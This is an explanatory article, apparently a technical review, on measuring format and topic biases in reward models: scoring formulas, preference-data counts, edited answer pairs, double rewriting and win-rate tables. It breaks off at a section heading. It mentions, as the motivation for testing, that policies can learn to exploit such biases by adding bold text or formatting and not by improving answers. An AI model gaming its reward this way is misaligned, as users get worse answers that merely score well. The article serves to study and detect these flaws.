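# Testing reward models for topic and format biases

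## What a reward model is, and when a preference counts as a bias

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down rules for one. They collect comparisons between answers, fit a network to them, and use its scores to train a chatbot's language model or to choose among that model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy.

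A reward model may score an answer higher because a few phrases are in bold or because it mentions a certain subject, even though neither makes the answer more useful. Because a policy is trained only on the score, it may learn to add bold text, which is easier than producing a better answer. Researchers test the reward model itself for these format and topic biases, preferably before anyone uses it to train a policy.

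### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most later work follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on example answers from hired labelers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

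To make the reward model, they took the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the network on those pairs to output a single number. Then they had the policy answer about 31,000 prompts, scored its answers with the reward model, and adjusted the policy to score higher.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the training that follows pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reward models discussed here belong to preference tuning, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style. This complicates the search for style biases, because a reward model is meant to prefer some styles over others.

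Developers can use the scores in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N, in which they sample N answers, score them all and keep the top one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues called this "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training" in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), by contrast, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

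Developers usually combine PPO with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and because a policy that moves far from the starting model can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

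The same paper introduced DPO (direct preference optimisation), which requires no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy directly on ranked pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A reward model can still supply the ranking. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled five answers per prompt and used the highest-scored and lowest-scored as a pair for DPO.

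### What a score difference means

The link between scores and preferences is a formula that Bradley and Terry studied in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by e^r(A), and the chance depends only on the difference between the scores. For two answers A and B to a prompt x:

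P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the network whose scores make the labelers' recorded choices most probable, and for a single pair that means making this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's, and grows roughly linearly with the gap when the network scores the preferred answer lower.

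In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On one batch of prompts about political opinions, putting triple spaces between the words of an answer raised its score by 0.41 on average. On questions about events that never happened, adding plausible invented details raised it by 2.52. By the formula, a score gap of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a gap of 2.52 to about 93%.

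Those percentages are predictions about labelers, expressed as probabilities because labelers disagree. Labelers working for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model itself is deterministic, so if one answer scores 0.41 higher than another, best-of-N picks it over the other every time.

Converting an average gap into a percentage also hides how much the gap varies between pairs. If half the pairs had a gap of +2.82 and the other half had a gap of −2.00, the average gap would still be 0.41, but the average chance of preference would be 53%.

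### Why scores for different prompts cannot be compared

Suppose a reward model gives two answers about football scores of 3 and 2, and two answers about religion scores of −1 and −2. The model appears biased against religion. Adding 4 to both religion scores would remove the apparent bias, but the gap within each pair would still be 1 and the loss on each pair would still be 0.31. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't determine which of these sets of scores the model learns.

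The general argument takes one line. Replace r(x, y) by r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any amount that depends on the prompt x and not on the answer y. Then

[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

so every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the Bradley–Terry model as underdetermined for this reason.

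The constant also makes no difference when the reward model is used for best-of-N selection or training. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so the same answer wins. In training with a KL penalty, adding C(x) raises the expected reward on prompt x by C(x) for every policy, so the optimal policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma for any two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt.

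A real network does end up with some level for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a single network has to score every combination of prompt and answer, so the levels cannot be set independently. They depend on the network's initial weights and on what it carries over from one prompt to another, but the loss does not depend on whether they are right.

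This problem matters in practice when people combine reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median or minimum score across several models, which makes no sense if each model has its own level for the prompt. They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every pair's average towards zero. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier subtracted one constant from all scores so that the labelers' example answers averaged zero. That sets the overall level but doesn't change the differences between prompts.

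Some reward models learn from ratings of single answers, such as labels for toxicity or factual accuracy, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that the ambiguity does not arise for them. Developers can also try to make score levels meaningful. *PerSPL* (2026), a paper on learning from partly labelled preferences, examines a penalty that centres the scores of each pair. By itself, the penalty had little effect on accuracy within pairs, which fits the argument above because the penalty acts on how answers to different prompts rank against each other.

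For an ordinary reward model trained on same-prompt comparisons, evidence of a topic bias has to come from two answers to the same prompt, one that brings up the subject and one that doesn't. A higher average score on prompts about the subject is not evidence of bias. The gaps between the paired answers' scores can be compared across prompts, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant specific to each prompt.

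### Format, topic and conditional biases

A format bias is an unwarranted preference for how an answer is laid out or punctuated. Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers that contained bold text, removed the bold, and had reward models score both versions. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of the pairs. A model can also be biased against a feature. In the matching test for emojis, the same model scored the version with emojis higher only 15% of the time.

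A topic bias is an unwarranted preference for or against a subject, value, group or word that appears in the answer. In the best-known case, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unnecessarily. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed a "goblin-affine reward signal" from training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the signal was meant to flag good answers in the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality but accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures, which is a bias in content rather than layout.

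A conditional bias appears only for prompts of a certain kind, and it can concern format or topic. Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B for preferences about seven format features. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the model favoured only bold. On 64 requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists, a preference that a test on the broad mixture alone would have missed.

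### Biased by what standard?

A reward model's preference for lists is not necessarily a bias. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle probably wants numbered steps, so a reward model may be right to score them higher on such prompts. To call a preference a bias, a researcher needs a standard for what the preference should have been, and the main studies use different standards.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, use the human majority as their standard. For each of five features, they had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs, and counted how often reward models went against the majority. Reward models disagreed with the majority about 15% of the time for list-like structure, the lowest rate of the five, and more than 50% of the time for vagueness and for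 needless jargon. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. By this standard, most of the preference for lists accurately predicts what people like.

Zhang and colleagues use a stricter norm. If two answers are identical except for format, an unbiased reward model should favour each about half the time, so any consistent preference for lists is a bias, whether or not people share it. They are this strict because a policy can add formatting more easily than it can improve content, so rewarding even a format preference that people share may lead the policy to overuse formatting.

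Wang and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model asked which of two answers is better, in place of human annotators. They count a feature as a bias if it raises the reward model's score on average but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the answer with the feature less than half the time. This is much cheaper than hiring annotators, but it cannot detect a preference that the judge shares. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model often used as a judge, chose the version with emojis in 86.75% of pairs. If GPT-4 Turbo were the judge, the same preference for emojis in a reward model would not count as a bias. The figure may not hold for newer judges, but that has to be tested.

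Testers who use a stated norm such as correctness do not need to ask readers what they prefer. The invented details that Skywork-V2-8B rewarded with 2.52 extra points are false, however many readers find them convincing. But correctness cannot determine whether a preference for bold text is a bias, and the choice of standard depends on what the tester wants to claim. Without any standard, a test can measure a preference but cannot show whether it is a bias.

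Researchers study these biases with several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. Preference data can show what labelers favoured, and so what a reward model could have learned. Pairs of answers edited to differ in one feature test whether that feature changes the score. Scoring single words as if they were whole answers shows which subjects and values a model ranks high or low, as in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). Automated search looks for biases that nobody thought to test. Studies of the network's internal activations try to locate a preference within the network. Training experiments test what causes a bias and whether the policy learns it, and records of deployed systems can show whether it reached users.

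## Evidence from preference data and score correlations

The easiest way to look for a bias is to compare how often a feature, such as bold text, occurs in the preferred and rejected answers in a set of preference data. Researchers who also have a reward model can correlate the feature with its scores. A script can do both for hundreds of thousands of pairs, and nobody has to write new answers or hire annotators. The drawback is that two ordinary answers to a prompt differ in many ways.

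### Counting formats in preferred and rejected answers

Zhang and colleagues counted seven features in four datasets. LMSYS-Arena contains real conversations with more than 70 models, along with the users' votes. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares answers from 258 models with answers written by GPT-4. UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings of four answers per prompt, and RLHFlow-Preference merges many open datasets. The table shows five of the features, with the figure for preferred answers before the figure for rejected ones. Length is in words, and the other columns give the percentage of answers that contain the feature.

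| Dataset (pairs) | Labels from | Length | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow (700,000) | mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 2.15 / 1.89 |
| LMSYS-Arena (49,865) | people | 192 / 160 | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.20 / 1.08 |
| AlpacaEval (169,927) | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.58 / 1.32 |
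| UltraFeedback (61,135) | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 3.17 / 2.32 |

In all four datasets, the preferred answers are longer and more often contain bold, lists and links. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 prefers answers with emojis and links and that humans do not, but their counts don't quite support this. In LMSYS-Arena, where people voted, about 364 preferred answers and 309 rejected ones contain an emoji, and about 598 preferred answers and 539 rejected ones contain a link. Chance might explain these small gaps, but they are in the same direction as GPT-4's. GPT-4's emoji gap in UltraFeedback (0.08 percentage points) is even smaller than the human one (0.11), so the claimed difference for emojis depends on AlpacaEval alone.

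AlpacaEval is also poorly suited to comparing GPT-4's preferences with people's. It has by far the widest gap for bold, but one answer in every pair comes from GPT-4. If GPT-4 uses a lot of bold and also writes better answers than most of the 258 models, the preferred answers will contain more bold even when the judge ignores it. A fair comparison would have people and GPT-4 label the same pairs.

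The gaps in UltraFeedback are mostly narrower, although GPT-4 labeled that dataset too. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 was instructed to rate instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the response with the higher average rating was labeled as preferred.

Counts like these can give some indication of what a reward model will learn. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B was trained on the RLHFlow data, where emojis are slightly more common in rejected answers, and it usually scored answers lower when they had emojis. Its preferences match the direction of the counts for all six features other than length. The match is much weaker for Zephyr-Beta, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback. It favoured exclamation marks in 72% of edited pairs, even though they are more common in UltraFeedback's rejected answers (23.96%) than in its chosen ones (22.50%). Zhang and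 colleagues nevertheless call its biases consistent with its training data.

### Pairs in which only one answer has the feature

Percentages over all answers include pairs in which both answers contain a list, and those pairs don't show whether people like lists. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the preferred answer has a list, and c the share in which only the rejected answer has one. The gap between the two percentages in the table is b − c. The more useful number is b / (b + c), how often annotators chose the answer with a list when only one answer had one.

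The difference b − c does not determine how often users chose the answer with a list when only one of the two answers had one. For lists in LMSYS-Arena, b − c is 7.17 percentage points. If only one answer has a list in 30% of pairs, users chose the list in 62% of those pairs. If only one has a list in 15% of pairs, users chose it in 74% of them.

A contingency table solves this by sorting the pairs into four cells: both answers have the feature, neither has it, only the preferred answer has it, or only the rejected answer has it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such tables for 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, which all four of the reward models they tested had trained on. They identified list structure with an automatic formatting check. The 65.5% for structure mentioned earlier comes from these tables, and the corresponding figure for jargon is 54.4%.

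The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into score differences. If a reward model's only input were whether an answer is structured, its loss would be smallest when it scored structured answers higher by d, where σ(d) = 0.655, so d = ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.18 for jargon. A real reward model also uses the rest of the answer, so its best-fitting bonus for structure could be larger or smaller. Taken alone, though, the preference for jargon in this sample justifies only a small bonus.

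### From slight imbalances to strong correlations

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, in *SEAL*, call the mark that a feature of the training data leaves on a reward model a "feature imprint". The best-known early measurements concern length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions; Stack, where upvotes on technical answers decided the preference; and RLCD, where a language model was instructed to write good and bad replies. Each reward model scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt, and the researchers correlated score with length within each set. This avoids comparing scores across prompts, where they have no common level.

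| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

WebGPT has the smallest imbalance and the strongest correlation, so the counts are a poor predictor of how strongly a reward model's scores will depend on length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap on each training pair during training. On most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, which means the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model mostly scored the longer answer higher, including on pairs where that was wrong. A small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer wins may therefore have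 had an outsized effect.

They also balanced the data by dropping pairs until, at each size of length difference, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT the correlation vanished, but accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Balancing the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward model is free of the bias.

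These figures describe reward models built on Llama-7B in 2023, and some newer models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems, because a correct solution can be padded without becoming wrong. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured padded solutions. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, gave correct solutions lower scores when they were padded and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. A test only for a positive correlation with length would miss this opposite bias.

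### When people and reward models lean in opposite directions

A feature's correlation with scores is more informative when compared with its correlation with human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues computed both on edited pairs for five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness). They used the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable is a yes-or-no choice. Averaged over the features, the correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's choices.

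The paper's introduction describes the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' preferences than of human ones. That phrase compares 0.36 with 0.12, but the human figure is −0.12. On average, people slightly preferred the answer with less of the feature, while the reward model preferred the answer with more of it. The phrase suggests that the model exaggerates a human preference, which would be a milder fault than reversing it.

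The sizes of the correlations are hard to compare because disagreement among annotators pulls the human correlation towards zero, while a reward model's scores have no such noise. This noise doesn't reverse a correlation, so the difference in sign is more reliable than the difference in size. However, the signs differ only on average. For structure, the human correlation was positive, so reward models may be exaggerating a human preference there.

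The measured preference for jargon depends on the data. In the Skywork training pairs, people slightly preferred answers with jargon. The correlation between jargon and human preference was lower on the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues think that annotators notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers, and that in ordinary data it is mixed with other differences. For instance, jargon may be more common in answers from a model that is accurate on the subject.

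### Finding features without naming them first

All of these counts begin with a list of features that somebody thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead extract the list from the data. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then breaks the difference down into 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong, then describes how the answers differ. A second language model checks whether the description fits up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions fail.

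The last step is a regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the amount of the feature in answer A minus the amount in answer B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures the feature's association with the annotators' choices among pairs with the same length difference. Movva and colleagues report β as a change in win rate, in percentage points.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively right answers because embeddings probably don't capture correctness. In LMArena, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold was associated with a win rate 19 points higher, and refusing the request with one 31 points lower. Other preferences varied by dataset. For example, flippant jokes did well on Reddit and in LMArena but badly in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Developers often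 train a reward model on a mixture of such datasets, which can contain contradictory preferences.

Annotators within one dataset disagree as well. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers in paragraphs rather than bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. For them, a reward model that follows the majority is biased towards bullet points.

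The readable features predicted annotators' choices with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766. The features therefore account for roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and any bias in the remaining third stays hidden. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that annotators had written down. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of pairs, against 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

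Benchmarks can contain such patterns too. *UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar search to RewardBench 2, a set of prompts and answers for grading reward models. In the benchmark's "Focus" subset, nine of the ten strongest features concerned mainly length and formatting rather than word choice, and they were associated with rejected answers. The paper presents this as recovering known biases of reward models, but the search didn't use a reward model. The pattern was also the opposite in the datasets Zhang and colleagues counted, where length and most formatting were associated with preferred answers. Still, the result shows that a reward model could do well on this subset just by giving low scores to long, heavily formatted answers.

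Another possible artefact is the identity of the model that wrote the answer. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores vary with how closely the writing resembles that of particular language models. They also cite earlier evidence that reward models rank answers from their own model family slightly higher on average. A reward model could learn this bias from data in which one model's answers usually win, but the correlation alone does not prove that the data caused it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) includes annotations and memorisation measures for individual answers, which would help others check this once they are public.

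### Confounding

Longer answers are often more complete, and completeness is a good reason to prefer an answer. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs the longer answer is more complete, in 20 the shorter answer is more complete, and in 20 the two are equally complete. One group of annotators always chooses the more complete answer and tosses a coin when the two are equally complete. On average, they choose the longer answer in 60 + 10 = 70 pairs, even though they don't care about length. A second group that ignores completeness and picks the longer answer 70% of the time would produce the same count.

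A researcher can tell the two groups apart only by measuring how complete the answers are. On the 20 pairs whose answers are equally complete, the first group picks the longer answer half the time, while the second group still picks it 70% of the time.

A reward model trained on the first group's choices may learn to favour length, because length is easy for a network to detect and completeness is hard. A model that always scores the longer answer higher agrees with the annotators on 70 pairs and is wrong on all 20 in which the shorter answer is more complete. So annotators with sound judgement can produce a biased reward model. A reward model that had learned to recognise completeness would also give longer answers higher scores on average, so Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to reward.

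Statistical controls help with qualities that someone has measured. Movva and colleagues control for word count. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the reward model length, signs of refusal, toxicity and the similarity between prompt and answer as separate inputs, which makes their influence easier to inspect. Completeness and relevance are harder to measure, but they are the qualities most likely to explain a correlation that isn't caused by bias.

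Movva and colleagues found a real case of this in Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, even after controlling for length. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators were probably right to mark those answers down. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices might still learn to penalise the subject itself, even when a user asks how to cut their household's emissions. To check, a tester needs two answers to that question that differ in little except whether they mention sustainability.

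## Evidence from pairs of answers that differ in one feature

A tester can take an answer about household emissions, remove the mention of sustainability but keep the advice, and have the reward model score both versions. The scores are comparable because both versions answer the same prompt, and completeness can't explain a gap because both give the same advice. Any gap therefore comes from the edit, but it is hard to make an edit that changes only one thing.

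### The procedure and its three measures

The tester first chooses prompts, because a reward model may favour a feature only on some of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues picked prompts to suit each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they sampled 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. Sycophancy requires an opinion to flatter, so they generated 100 questions that express one, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 research questions, for which a vague answer is clearly worse.

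The tester then takes an answer to each prompt and makes an edited pair, two versions that should differ only in the feature. The reward model scores both versions, and the tester subtracts. For pair i, the gap is

Δᵢ = r(xᵢ, version with the feature) − r(xᵢ, version without it)

Researchers summarise the gaps over N pairs in three ways:

bias strength = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

skew = (1/N) Σ I(Δᵢ > 0)

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |I(Δᵢ > 0) − hᵢ|

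Here I(Δᵢ > 0) is 1 if the reward model prefers the version with the feature and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is 1 if most human annotators prefer that version and 0 otherwise. Bias strength is an average number of points, skew is how often the reward model prefers the version with the feature, and the miscalibration rate is how often the reward model and the human majority disagree. Wang and colleagues use bias strength, and Bharadwaj and colleagues use the other two.

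Bias strength and skew can indicate opposite biases. Suppose a feature raises the score by 0.1 points in 90 pairs and lowers it by 2 points in the other 10. The skew is 90%, but the bias strength is −0.11. When best-of-N chooses between answers of equal quality, the skew is the better guide, because even a tiny bonus decides which answer wins. If the answers differ a lot in quality, a bonus of 0.1 will rarely change which one wins, so the size of the feature's effect matters more.

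### What else changes in a rewrite

A tester can make some edits without a rewriter, such as deleting the markup for bold text while leaving every word in place. Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score uncertainty by adding a fixed phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", to the start of an answer, so they knew exactly which words changed. When the correct answer carried this phrase, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%.

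Most features are harder to isolate, so testers use a language model to rewrite the answer. One sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues concerns length. The short version lists three benefits of exercise in a single sentence. The long version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". A higher score for the long version could therefore come from its length, its additional facts, or its jargon.

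This problem is worst for topics, because mentioning a new subject always adds content. If adding a sentence about sustainability lowers the score, the reward model may penalize the subject, or it may penalize any sentence the user didn't ask for. Adding an equally irrelevant sentence of the same length about another subject instead, and comparing the scores, would help to separate the two explanations.

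Rewriters also make changes unrelated to their instructions. GPT-4o, which these studies often use, corrects spelling mistakes while editing something else. If the tester compares the original with the rewrite, the difference in their scores includes the effect of the corrected spelling.

### Rewriting twice

As a simple remedy, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose in *RATE* to compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. For example, to test for a preference for positive sentiment, they have GPT-4o turn a positive answer negative, then turn the negative version positive again. The two rewrites differ in sentiment, but both have clean spelling because GPT-4o produced both.

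The algebra is short. Suppose the feature adds τ points, and let q stand for the points that an answer gets for everything the rewriter may change by accident. For an original that has the feature:

original − rewrite = (τ + q_original) − q_rewrite = τ + (q_original − q_rewrite)

second rewrite − first rewrite = (τ + q_second) − q_first

The first comparison is off by the tidying's effect on the score. In the second, if the rewriter leaves answers in much the same state each time, q_second and q_first are equal on average, so the average difference in score is τ.

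To test this, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changes its score from a reward model, FsfairX. The first letter should have no effect. They then misspelled words only in the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews had typos in 30% of its words and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, also had no typos, and scored −5.6.

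The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is therefore −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 points, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. The pattern also held on average. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero, as did the estimate from a plain comparison of reviews with and without an initial vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

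Reber and colleagues distinguish three quantities that a tester might want, using names from medical trials:

ATT = E[r(with) − r(without) | the original has the feature]

ATU = E[r(with) − r(without) | the original lacks the feature]

ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU, where p is the share of originals with the feature

ATT is the average treatment effect on the treated, ATU the effect on the untreated, and ATE the effect over all answers. They can differ a lot because a language model tends to put emojis where they suit the conversation. Removing those emojis (ATT) may lower the score even if adding emojis to a serious answer (ATU) also lowers it. A tester who wants to know what a policy would gain by adding emojis to answers that lack them needs the ATU.

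The algebra also shows that a single rewrite is good enough when the errors from tidying cancel in the ATE. They cancel if half the originals have the feature and spelling mistakes are equally common in both halves, because tidying then raises the score of the version without the feature in one half and the version with it in the other. In the vowel experiment they could not cancel, because only one half had typos. They also fail to cancel when a tester edits in one direction only, because the tidied version then always has the feature or always lacks it.

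Wang and colleagues took that risk to save money. For the biases that their automated search proposed, they used the original answer as the version without the feature and had a rewriter add it. They instructed the rewriters to leave mistakes alone unless the edit required a change, and they used three rewriters from different companies so that the result would not depend on one model's tendencies. When they checked the edits, at least 91.8% of the rewritten answers contained the intended feature for 16 of 17 features. The exception was long bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas, which appeared in 77.3% of the rewrites but also in 29.7% of the originals. Because those rates differ by only 48 percentage points, the measured gap is probably about half the true effect.

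Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini grade how well each pair isolated its feature, and most pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10. But GPT-5 mini was one of the three rewriters, so it graded some of its own rewrites and may have missed unintended changes that it tends to make.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's accidental changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and those changes must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting, but the exercise example still appears to break the first assumption. If GPT-4o adds jargon whenever it lengthens an answer and drops it whenever it shortens one, a second rewrite can't separate the effect of jargon from the effect of length.

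The feature being changed also has to make sense for the answer. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data was a neutral question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, it asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". If a reward model gives this version a lower score, the reason may be the odd English rather than the negative tone.

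Even so, the correction can be large. In one sample, ArmoRM, another reward model, gave an informal list of the advantages of solid-state drives a score of 0.134. A longer rewrite scored 0.174, and a shortened rewrite of that scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 points when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.010 when it is compared with the second rewrite. Across several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller length effects when they used double rewrites than when they compared ordinary long and short answers. They suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such ordinary comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60, so expense is a weak reason to skip the second rewrite.

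### Seven models and six formats

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of format preferences. They tested bold, emoji and four other formats, counting an affirmative tone as a format. Each test used 200 pairs made from answers that seven open-weight language models gave to real user prompts. The table shows how often each tested model preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

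| Model | Type | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | reward model that scores several qualities | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | model that compares two answers | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
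| Skywork-Critic | language model trained as a judge | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Zephyr-Beta | DPO policy | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |
| OffsetBias | Bradley–Terry reward model | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

Zephyr-Beta has no reward model, so Zhang and colleagues used the score that DPO implies, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability of writing an answer and the starting model's. Win rates suit this comparison because the models score on different scales. FsfairX gave the film reviews scores between about −5 and −8, while ArmoRM's scores for the drives differed only in the second decimal place, so a gap of 0.05 would be large for ArmoRM but trivial for FsfairX.

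With 200 pairs, chance can move a win rate by several points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of pairs. For a model with no preference, p is 0.5, so the margin is 6.9 points either way. The margin is smaller for win rates further from 50%, about 3 points for FsfairX's 95.5% on bold and about 5 points for its 15% on emojis. Of the 42 figures in the table, 38 lie outside the range from 43% to 57%, compared with about two expected if none of the models had any preferences.

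Zhang and colleagues understate some of the bias they found. They describe Zephyr-Beta as biased only on exclamation marks and links, and they credit ArmoRM with less format bias because it was built to judge several aspects of content. But their neutral rate is 50%, so a model that avoids a feature is also biased. Zephyr-Beta chose the affirmative version only 21% of the time, which is further from 50% than its 72% for exclamation marks. ArmoRM chose the version with a link only 27% of the time. A policy trained on ArmoRM's scores might learn to leave out links that users need.

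Links are also a less clean test than bold, because removing a link changes the content as well as the format. The link may have been a useful source or an address that the language model made up, so either version might deserve the higher score. The margins of error above don't cover this problem, since they account only for chance in which pairs were sampled.

The last row shows that removing some biases can leave others in place or make them worse. OffsetBias is FsfairX fine-tuned on data designed to remove several biases, but not the format biases tested here. After fine-tuning, the preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, which is more than chance would explain. Reber and colleagues tested the same two models for length bias with double rewrites. They concluded that OffsetBias had improved less than a simple comparison suggests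 and may now penalise complexity.

### Comparing the model's choices with people's

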